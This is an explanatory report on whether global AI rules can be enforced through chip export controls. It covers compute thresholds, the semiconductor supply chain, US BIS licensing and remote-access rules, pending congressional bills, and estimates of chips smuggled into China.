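# Can Global AI Rules Be Enforced? Chip Controls and the Precedent of Cross-Border Digital Regulation

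## What does it take to enforce an AI rule across borders, and why do chips matter?

AI rules are legal duties and prohibitions for people who build or use artificial intelligence systems, such as a duty to test a powerful model before release or a ban on training one above a certain size. Enforcing a rule means punishing people who break it or taking away their means of breaking it. Within one country, regulators, courts and police do this. Enforcement across borders is harder because the company or government that breaks the rule may have no staff, offices or property in the country that wrote it. Almost any national rule on advanced AI eventually faces this problem, because most leading AI developers are American or Chinese but their users live all over the world.

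### Law reaches further than force

International lawyers separate the power to make law for conduct abroad (jurisdiction to prescribe) from the power to carry that law out (jurisdiction to enforce). Kamminga (2020), in the encyclopedia entry *Extraterritoriality*, traces the limits of both to a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice. A French and a Turkish vessel had collided on the high seas, Turkish nationals had died, and France disputed Turkey's right to try a French national over the collision. The court strictly limited enforcement: unless a treaty or custom permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". It left states wide discretion to make law for conduct abroad. Kamminga thinks state practice is narrower than that, and that a state needs a sufficient connection with the foreign conduct it wants to regulate.

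In commercial matters, the connection usually comes from the effects principle, which lets a state regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its own territory. An American court stated the principle in 1945 in a case against the Aluminum Company of America, and European governments have since relied on it in competition cases against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. An AI rule could rest on the same principle, since a model trained in one country can cause harm in another. Countries disagree about how far the principle extends, and the same question arises within the United States. New York limits its law on advanced AI to models developed or operated at least partly in New York, while California's law has no such limit. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, considers the New York version more likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

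None of this lets an inspector into a foreign data centre. Even when a government can lawfully regulate a foreign developer, it needs something within its reach to act on, such as a sale or a shipment.

### Five requirements

For a rule to bind people abroad in practice, five conditions have to hold at once:

1. The rule is clear enough that a developer can know, and an outsider can judge, whether a given act breaks it.
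2. Somebody can detect a breach.
3. The offender wants something that others can withhold.
4. Some authority has the legal and practical power to withhold it.
5. That authority is willing to do so, and to go on doing so when it costs money or friends.

Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another. In 1982 the United States forbade non-American firms to export oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and in 1996 it set out to penalise foreign firms that dealt in property Cuba had expropriated. Both rules were law, and the United States could hurt firms that wanted American business. But, as Kamminga recounts, the affected states protested and passed "blocking statutes", laws to counter the foreign measures. The United States eventually suspended enforcement under this pressure from its own allies, and so failed the fifth condition.

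Governments have two levers that could meet the third condition for AI. They can withhold the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, as the United States does through its export rules. They can also use access to their markets, by fining foreign companies or shutting them out. This second lever is behind the Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules to companies and governments elsewhere. Each lever can work where the other doesn't. A military laboratory has no customers to lose, but it does need chips. Market access still matters to a company that already owns all the chips it wants, because it needs people to buy its product. The chip lever needs more explanation, starting with what chips supply.

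### Compute and the thresholds that count it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train AI systems, and that they and their customers use to run them. The unit for counting it is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. The think tank Third Way, in *What Are Frontier AI Models*, suggests picturing an abacus: compute is roughly the number of times the beads move. For a training run, the total is a simple product:

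training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of training

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), by researchers at OpenAI, universities and research institutes, mentions a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips announced by Amazon's cloud business. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. At 40% of its peak, the cluster would complete 8 × 10^18 operations per second, reaching 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^26 in a little under five months. The chip systems alone would draw more than 25 megawatts. The legal thresholds count the total operations in a training run, though *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes them as operations per second.

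Lawmakers count compute because it tracks capability better than anything else they can measure before a model exists. Researchers have found that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, as compute, data and model size grow. These "scaling laws" are less reliable for particular skills, which can appear suddenly, but developers have acted on them anyway. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350 million-fold in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, and the rest of the growth came from spending more money on more chips.

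A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. A much lower threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose. The Commission first proposed 10^22 FLOP for this and settled on 10^23, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

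American rules use 10^26, though no longer at federal level. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 obliged developers to report training runs above that figure, with a lower line of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The figure survives in state law. By October 2026, as the American Enterprise Institute reported in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones:

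- California's SB 53, already in force, sets the line at 10^26 operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run.
- New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, a date that appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).
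- Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, also uses 10^26 and takes effect on the same day as New York's. It is the only one of the three to require independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

These state laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and the penalties are light. In Illinois, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold where the heavier duties begin. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override the state laws and let the federal government block a model.

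A compute threshold makes a clear rule because a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will exceed it. It is harder for regulators to detect which models do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the European and American schemes both rely on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. California's technology department must begin a yearly review of definitions by January 2027, and as part of it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

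A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as training compute grows. In early 2024 no publicly known model had passed 10^26. By October 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts estimated that a few had, including models from OpenAI and xAI. If training compute doubles every six months, it grows tenfold, the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about twenty months. A threshold can also miss risky models. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were below 10^26 at the time, though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American ones. As methods improve, a given capability also takes less compute, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. The Commission must amend the European threshold when necessary, but there is no formula for doing so.

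### Why compute is easier to control than the other ingredients

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, compute and people with the skill to combine them. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the best of these for regulators to target, because it has four properties.

Computing power is detectable because a large training run needs thousands of chips in one place, with the electricity and cooling to run them. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class existed in 2023. Computing power is also excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if need be by unplugging it, and a chip running one user's job cannot run another's at the same time. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Its supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of firms controlling the hardest steps.

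Data and algorithms behave differently. Once somebody publishes a method, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original changes nothing. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed. Trained models sit somewhere in between. A company can keep its model on its own servers, but a thief who copies the file has the whole thing, and an open-weight model is there for anyone to download. The paper's authors rated each ingredient, and the finished model, on the four properties:

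| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, and the "high" for detectability needs some caution. A government can find a data centre from satellite images and power bills, but a state determined to hide one could put it underground or inside another industrial site. Finding the building also does not reveal what the machines inside are computing. Most large data centres hold mainly general-purpose hardware, and those with AI chips run many jobs besides training. The "high" in the last column matters because few companies can produce a frontier model, so a regulator that can deny access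 to its market has only those few to deal with.

The contrast between compute and trained models also determines when in a model's life a rule should apply. In most industries, regulators act when a product is sold or used. Sastry and colleagues think this would be too late for the most severe AI risks, so they want rules on development as well. Training takes a huge cluster, but running a single copy of the trained model may take only a few dozen chips, too few to spot, and criminals or a hostile state may have stolen that copy. Mass deployment remains visible because serving millions of customers takes a great deal of compute (Amazon's cloud business put running models, as opposed to training them, at 90% of its AI workload). A small group running one dangerous copy is harder to detect, and chip controls are a poor tool against it.

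### From lithography machine to data centre

Chip controls get most of their force from the fourth property, concentration, which results from how the chips are made. The process starts with lithography, in which a machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Chipmakers can make some high-end chips without these machines, but significantly less efficiently. In 2023, for example, Huawei was selling phones with a Chinese-made chip of the 7-nanometre class, the generation at which high-end chips begin.

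ASML's machines go to factories that make logic chips, the processors that do the arithmetic. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it held about 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung of South Korea held the rest. TSMC builds to other companies' designs, and its biggest customer for AI processors is Nvidia, an American company that held more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in the early 2020s. That figure excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

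AI chips need data quickly, so they carry high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. The main makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Joining the memory and processor into one unit is a separate step called advanced packaging, and TSMC does much of that as well. Manufacturers then mount the packaged chips in servers, typically eight to a machine, with networking gear that lets thousands of them work together. Server assemblers include Foxconn and Quanta of Taiwan and Dell and Supermicro of the United States. Many more firms can assemble a server than can make the chips inside it, so a chip can pass through many more companies from this point on.

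The data centre is the last link in the chain and can cost several billion dollars. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the business of renting out compute, and most AI developers rent. This makes enforcement easier, because a cloud provider keeps possession of its chips and can cut off a customer's access, whereas a chip that someone has bought and shipped abroad can't be recalled.

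This has two consequences for the fourth requirement, an authority able to withhold supply. First, a supply that has been cut off is hard to replace, because a new chip factory takes years to build and costs many billions of dollars. Second, no single government controls the chain. The Netherlands has authority over ASML, Taiwan over TSMC, South Korea over most of the memory makers, and the United States over Nvidia, so a lasting embargo needs most of these governments to cooperate. Bernabei and colleagues add that the materials and supplies for chipmaking come from many more countries. Kazakhstan, South Africa and others supply metals, and China is among the countries that supply wafers, photomasks and gases. China has used this position to respond to American chip controls with its own export controls on chipmaking raw materials.

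Concentration is also the only one of these properties that can disappear. Chips will always be physical and countable, but a rival can build a second supply chain, and being cut off gives it a good reason to try. China was already working towards one before the American controls of October 2022, and observers disagree about how much those controls have sped up the effort. Ansari treats the concentration of manufacturing as temporary, lasting about as long as engineers would need to develop and spread the technical controls that depend on it.

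### What a regulator could do with compute

Sastry and colleagues propose three uses for compute, and they disagree among themselves about which measures, if any, would be wise.

Visibility means knowing who is building what. Governments can learn something from public information about chip purchases and data centres. They could learn more by requiring cloud companies to report very large computing jobs and run know-your-customer checks, which establish who is renting and who owns the renter. Another proposal is an international registry of AI chips. All of this serves the second requirement, detection. It would also put commercially and strategically valuable information in one place, making it a target for spies.

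Allocation means changing who gets compute and how much, as export controls and subsidies for university researchers do. A more ambitious version is a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments buy most of the leading chips as they are made and release them at a pace they think safe. If AI seemed to be moving too fast for society to adapt, the reserve might deliver half of every order and hold the other half for at least six months. This raises serious objections, since chips lose value in storage, prices would probably rise, and whoever ran the reserve would control how fast AI develops. Governments could also pool their compute in a joint laboratory, modelled on the European physics centre CERN. Each member's contribution would partly reassure the others, because a country that has put most of its chips into the joint laboratory has fewer left for a secret project.

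The paper defines enforcement as preventing or responding to a breach. The simplest methods are to refuse to sell an offender more chips or to have a cloud company close the offender's account. This could be quick, but it works only on those who still need to buy chips or rent computing power. For chips already sold, the paper considers limits built into the hardware, such as a cap on how many chips can be networked together, or a lock that opens only when several parties agree to a training run. It describes these ideas as highly speculative and presents them as directions for research.

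## What legal powers over chips abroad already exist?

A government can block further chip sales to an offender only if its law covers those sales. Many advanced AI chips never enter the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, a server company assembles them elsewhere in Asia, and the buyer may be in Malaysia. The United States still claims authority over these sales under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and "transfers" within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules and grants or refuses licences.

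### From a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia

A Taiwanese server maker that wants to sell a thousand Nvidia H200 chips to a data-centre company in Malaysia must first find out whether American law applies to them. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to foreign-made goods, including chips, that are the direct product of certain American software or technology, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Chip designers depend on American design software and TSMC's factories use American machines, so in practice the rule covers every leading AI chip, whoever designed it. It applies whatever the destination, and BIS kept that worldwide scope in its latest rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

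The seller then looks the product up on the Commerce Control List, the official catalogue of restricted goods. AI chips are under entry 3A090, and computers containing them are under 4A090. The main test is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same score at either precision. The strictest entry starts at 4,800 TPP, or at 1,600 for chips with high performance relative to their area. An H200 scores about 15,800.

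TSMC cannot always tell what a customer's design is for, and the customer may lie. In January 2025 BIS therefore set due-diligence procedures for chip factories and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip. It can overcome this presumption if, for example, the designer or the packaging company is on an approved list. In November 2026 BIS restricted these ways of overcoming the presumption for designers based in certain countries.

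Whether the sale needs a licence depends partly on where the chips are going. China has been a restricted destination since October 2022, and BIS later added several dozen other countries. On 19 November 2026, BIS began to require licences for Malaysia and four other countries. A buyer with an American parent company is exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

The buyer's nationality can also trigger a licence requirement. A company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, needs a licence wherever it takes delivery, and so do its foreign subsidiaries. This has been the law since 17 November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), so a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence three years before other Malaysian buyers did. Sandler, Travis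 & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* traces part of some exporters' later doubt about the requirement to January 2025, when BIS moved it into a new rule that it soon stopped enforcing. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that the requirement still applied.

The seller must also check the buyer against the Entity List, which names companies and institutions that can receive American-controlled goods only under licence. BIS can apply a wider version of the foreign direct product rule to particular entities on the list, as it did to a group of Chinese entities in December 2024 (Holland & Knight, 2024). A listed company can get around the list by buying through an unlisted affiliate. BIS wrote a rule in 2025 to cover affiliates, but suspended it for a year that November (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025).

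Finally, a sale that would not otherwise need a licence can require one because of what the buyer will do with the chips. Weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence are long-standing examples. These end-use controls apply when the seller has "knowledge" of the use. Under the regulations, that includes being aware that the use is highly probable, and a seller who deliberately avoids finding out also counts as knowing.

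When a licence is required, the outcome depends on BIS's review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses unless the applicant can show exceptional reasons. Under "case-by-case" review, it weighs each application. A seller who ships without a licence faces a civil penalty of up to $374,474 per violation (Compute Law Blog, 2026) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

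These penalties deter a company like TSMC or Dell far more than a small reseller with no American assets, because nobody can collect a fine from the reseller. BIS agents also cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia without Malaysia's agreement. BIS can still cut the reseller off from American-controlled goods, which hurts a firm with a long-term business in chips but not one set up for a single shipment.

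### From October 2022 to the H200

BIS first restricted AI chips as a class on 7 October 2022, together with supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The original test combined a chip's processing speed with how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS dropped the data-exchange criterion and adopted the current test.

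In 2024 BIS offered data centres abroad advance approval to receive chips, so that they could avoid applying for a licence for every shipment. In return, operators had to report twice a year on the chips they had received and how customers were using their compute, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). This is an early example of a government obtaining regular information about what foreign data centres do, though only from operators who wanted the approval.

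The much more ambitious AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies would have had almost free access, arms-embargoed countries almost none, and everyone else a quota. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the quota for a middle-tier country as 790 million TPP, roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A government could have doubled it by giving the United States certain assurances. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, trusted companies from allied countries could have built data centres elsewhere, but only if they kept at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in allied territory and less than 7% in any one country outside it.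 The rule would also have restricted the export of some trained models.

No other rule has come as close to a worldwide system for allocating compute. The United States imposed this one on countries that had no part in writing it, and both industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until BIS formally repealed it in November 2026.

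Policy towards China then loosened. In January 2026, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and must already be on sale in the United States. The exporter has to meet a long list of conditions, of which these matter most for enforcement:

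- **Volume.** The processing power shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same product. The exporter must also show that American orders will not suffer delays.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications, though it may test a sample from each batch. It must be American and have no financial stake in the deal.
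- **Customer checks.** The recipient must have procedures to keep out military users and other prohibited parties, including those who would connect remotely. The exporter has to give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, among them Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- **Trained models.** If the recipient rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may pass on models trained on the chips to users missing from the licence, unless BIS agrees.

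The policy covers only exports from the United States, so an H200 made in Taiwan must travel to America before it can go to China. Oddly, Chinese companies' applications to receive H200s in China get case-by-case review, while their subsidiaries in Malaysia still face a presumption of denial for the same chip. By December 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under these licences, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

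The 2018 act made all these reversals easy because it lets BIS change the rules without advance notice or public consultation. BIS can close a gap in the rules within days, but anyone planning around a restriction, in the United States or abroad, knows that the next administration may drop it.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was outside the export rules. A data centre could therefore rent customers in China the use of chips that nobody could ship to them without a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to close this gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026).

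On 19 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the regulation *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Federal Register document 2026-23529). It requires a licence from anyone who exports, reexports or transfers an AI chip knowing that it will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is and whoever owns it. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

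The licence requirement applies to the chip, not the cloud service, so the old advice still partly holds. Operators that already own their chips are covered because the regulations treat a change of use as a transfer. If a Malaysian company buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them in bulk to a Chinese AI developer, it needs a licence at that point. The same applies to anyone who acquired the chips second-hand. Building the chips into a foreign-made machine does not avoid the requirement, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with little American content does not apply.

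Operators already providing significant compute to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of these earlier arrangements contestable, since BIS had told the industry for years that cloud computing was outside its rules.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, the sum of the individual chips' scores. The total covers a single data centre or a group of "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads over a network and work as one. Without the provision for linked sites, an operator could have split a large cluster between two buildings and kept each below the limit. The provision does not stop a customer from renting slightly less than the limit from each of several unconnected operators. Chips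 rented this way would be poorly suited to training one large model, because they would have to exchange data constantly, but they would work well enough for running many copies of a finished model.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user. A Chinese retailer can therefore keep renting large numbers of chips abroad for that purpose. The exemption makes the operator's job harder, because the same chips can train a language model and the operator has to know what its customer is using them for.

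The rule's other main part is a new licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. BIS threatens governments as well as companies. A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower standing in the American export system.

### How much computing is 12,000,000 TPP?

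An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, leaving aside a shortcut for sparse data that doubles the advertised figure. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The Diffusion Rule's quota gives the same answer, since 790 million TPP divided by 50,000 chips is 15,800. The threshold in the November rule thus corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

To find how long these chips would need for a large training run, divide the threshold by 16 to get back to operations per second, and assume that the developer achieves 40% of the peak:

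12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion = 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second at peak

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second achieved

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 386 days

A customer just below the limit would thus need almost thirteen months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and more than ten years to reach the 10^26 FLOP in the American state laws. Training with 8-bit operations would about halve these times, because a chip does about twice as many of them per second. Amazon's announced cluster of 20,000 H100s is 26 times the limit.

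The limit is therefore low enough to keep a Chinese developer from training a frontier model in one rented data centre, but it does much less to restrict smaller projects. The same 760 chips could reach 10^23 FLOP, the EU's marker for a general-purpose model, in about four days. They could also run perhaps twenty copies of an existing large model, at a few dozen chips each.

This limit is on TPP, which measures how fast a group of chips can work, whereas the thresholds in the EU and state laws count the total work done in a training run. A regulator can check TPP without knowing anything about the customer's program. However, a customer who stays under a speed limit can still exceed any limit on total work by running the chips for long enough.

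### Cloud providers as a point of enforcement

The November rule requires data-centre operators to carry out know-your-customer checks and find out whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country or Macau owns or controls the customer, directly or through other companies. Giving operators this duty is sensible because they have contracts, payment records and network logs, and can cut a customer off.

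The checks still depend on what the operator can find out and wants to know. A Chinese developer can rent through a company registered in Singapore with local directors, or buy capacity from a reseller who rents it from the operator. The rule covers indirect access, but enforcing it requires somebody to trace the chain of ownership to its end. The operator also earns money from the customer it is supposed to investigate, and a large Chinese developer may be its best customer. The definition of "knowledge" helps by making an operator liable if it ignores obvious warning signs.

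Ownership is also easier to check than what a customer is training. Except under the recommender exemption, the rule does not require operators to find out what permitted customers are training. Enforcing rules on dangerous training runs would require that information, but many customers would object to the inspections needed to get it.

### Chipmaking machines and allied consent

China can escape chip controls by making its own chips, but it needs foreign machines to do so. American law alone can stop American toolmakers from selling to Chinese factories. The most important lithography company, ASML, is Dutch, and the Netherlands has never allowed it to ship extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China. In 2023, under American pressure, the Netherlands also began requiring licences for the more advanced of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip was made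 with DUV machines. Japan, home of the toolmaker Tokyo Electron, also restricted 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in 2023.

Allied controls have tended to be narrower than the American ones and to come later. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes how Washington usually tightens its own rules first and gives the Dutch and Japanese time to follow. Servicing is especially contentious because chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, and factories that already have them depend on the maker's engineers.

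The United States could try to restrict sales of allied chipmaking machines without allied consent. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines contain American technology, so the foreign direct product rule could cover them as it does TSMC's chips. A company that defied the rule could lose access to American parts, and ASML gets important components from California. But Dutch customs officers enforce Dutch law, and the staff who service ASML's machines in China work for a Dutch employer. If the Dutch government told ASML to ignore the American order, the company would have to break one country's law or the other's. The United States tried a similar approach with European makers of gas equipment in 1982 and had to give up.

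The proposed Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions. If they fail, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have to apply the foreign direct product rule to their chipmaking machines, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes two separate mechanisms in the bill. One would ban exports of certain machines, notably immersion DUV lithography systems, to anywhere in China. The other would cover every factory of five companies, which the Office of Senator Kim lists as the chipmakers CXMT, Hua Hong, SMIC and YMTC, along with Huawei.

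Negotiators have already softened the bill. They dropped a blanket ban on one kind of etching machine, and the bill would now let foreign companies service restricted machines in China with American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government still has good reason to object.

### Will Congress fix the controls in law?

The MATCH Act has moved through Congress alongside the AI Overwatch Act, which concerns the chips themselves. Faisal reports that the Overwatch bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips (Nvidia's generation after the H200) to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Congress would get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres, which would give BIS explicit congressional support for a control it has so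 far based on its own reading of an older statute.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to attach both bills to the annual defence bill, along with a third, the Chip Security Act, which covers tracking chips after export. China protested (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The last committee chairman whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December. A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December, and the House could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill included all three measures (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, relaying Bloomberg). None of them was yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

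Passage would make the controls harder to reverse. BIS can now loosen a rule as quickly as it tightens one, as its January 2026 policy on the H200 shows. Under the ban, a president who wanted to trade Blackwell chips for Chinese concessions would have to wait for it to expire or persuade Congress to change it, which would make American offers less credible, though it would make American threats more so.

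### National security and agreed safety rules

BIS did not design any of these powers to enforce an agreed rule on AI safety. It justified the January 2026 policy by the need to preserve American technological superiority. The November rule is meant to keep foreign militaries and intelligence services from using American computing power for weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. Neither depends on how carefully a developer tests its models, so a cautious Chinese laboratory faces the same restrictions as a reckless one. Export law also does not limit the chips an American company can buy and use at home. Even the H200 volume cap lets sales to China grow as long as American customers buy twice as many, which protects the American lead but does not limit the total.

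The 2018 act also allows export restrictions that help to fulfil the declared international obligations of the United States, so a president who had joined an agreement on AI could enforce part of it with existing licences and penalties. These measures would work only against foreign developers, so Congress would have to pass a domestic law to hold American companies to the same terms.

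## How well have the chip controls held?

American export controls have left China far behind the United States in computing power, but large numbers of restricted chips have still reached the country. The most detailed public estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power there. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, calculates H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so a Blackwell-generation B200 counts as about 2.5.

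### Counting smuggled chips

There is no register of smuggled chips, so Epoch AI made two estimates of the total, one from the export side and one from the Chinese side. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations described as diverted from their lawful route, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to account for allegations that may prove false and chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the chips each was likely to sell in a year, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two estimates produced the figure of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

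The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. The model's central assumption is a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. A quarter of the estimated 530,000 H100-equivalents is about 130,000, so the known cases amount to roughly that many after the discounts. The same cases would imply a total of 1.3 million if investigators had found only 10% of the trade, and about 165,000 if they had found 80%.

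Other researchers have reached similar figures. The think tank CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and projected a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI took part of its resale model from CNAS, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if their estimates were independent.

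Customs records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents at the manufacturer's prices in the two largest known smuggling cases, which were between $15,000 and $18,000 each. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is consistent with the smuggling of several hundred thousand chips.

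All these figures leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, a practice that was mostly legal until November 2026.

### The cases in court

American prosecutors have brought cases of very different sizes. The Justice Department's *US Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes one from November 2025, in which the defendants allegedly sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China. Agents stopped two further shipments, which included ten supercomputers with H100s. The 400 A100s have about as much computing power as 126 H100s.

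Operation Gatekeeper, announced on 8 December 2025, was larger. Prosecutors say in the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* that chips ended up in China, Hong Kong and elsewhere. They also charged the head of a Beijing company's American subsidiary with a separate conspiracy. Epoch AI concludes from the plea deal of one company, Hao Global, that 1,776 H100s reached China. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) points out that President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China on the same day that prosecutors announced the operation.

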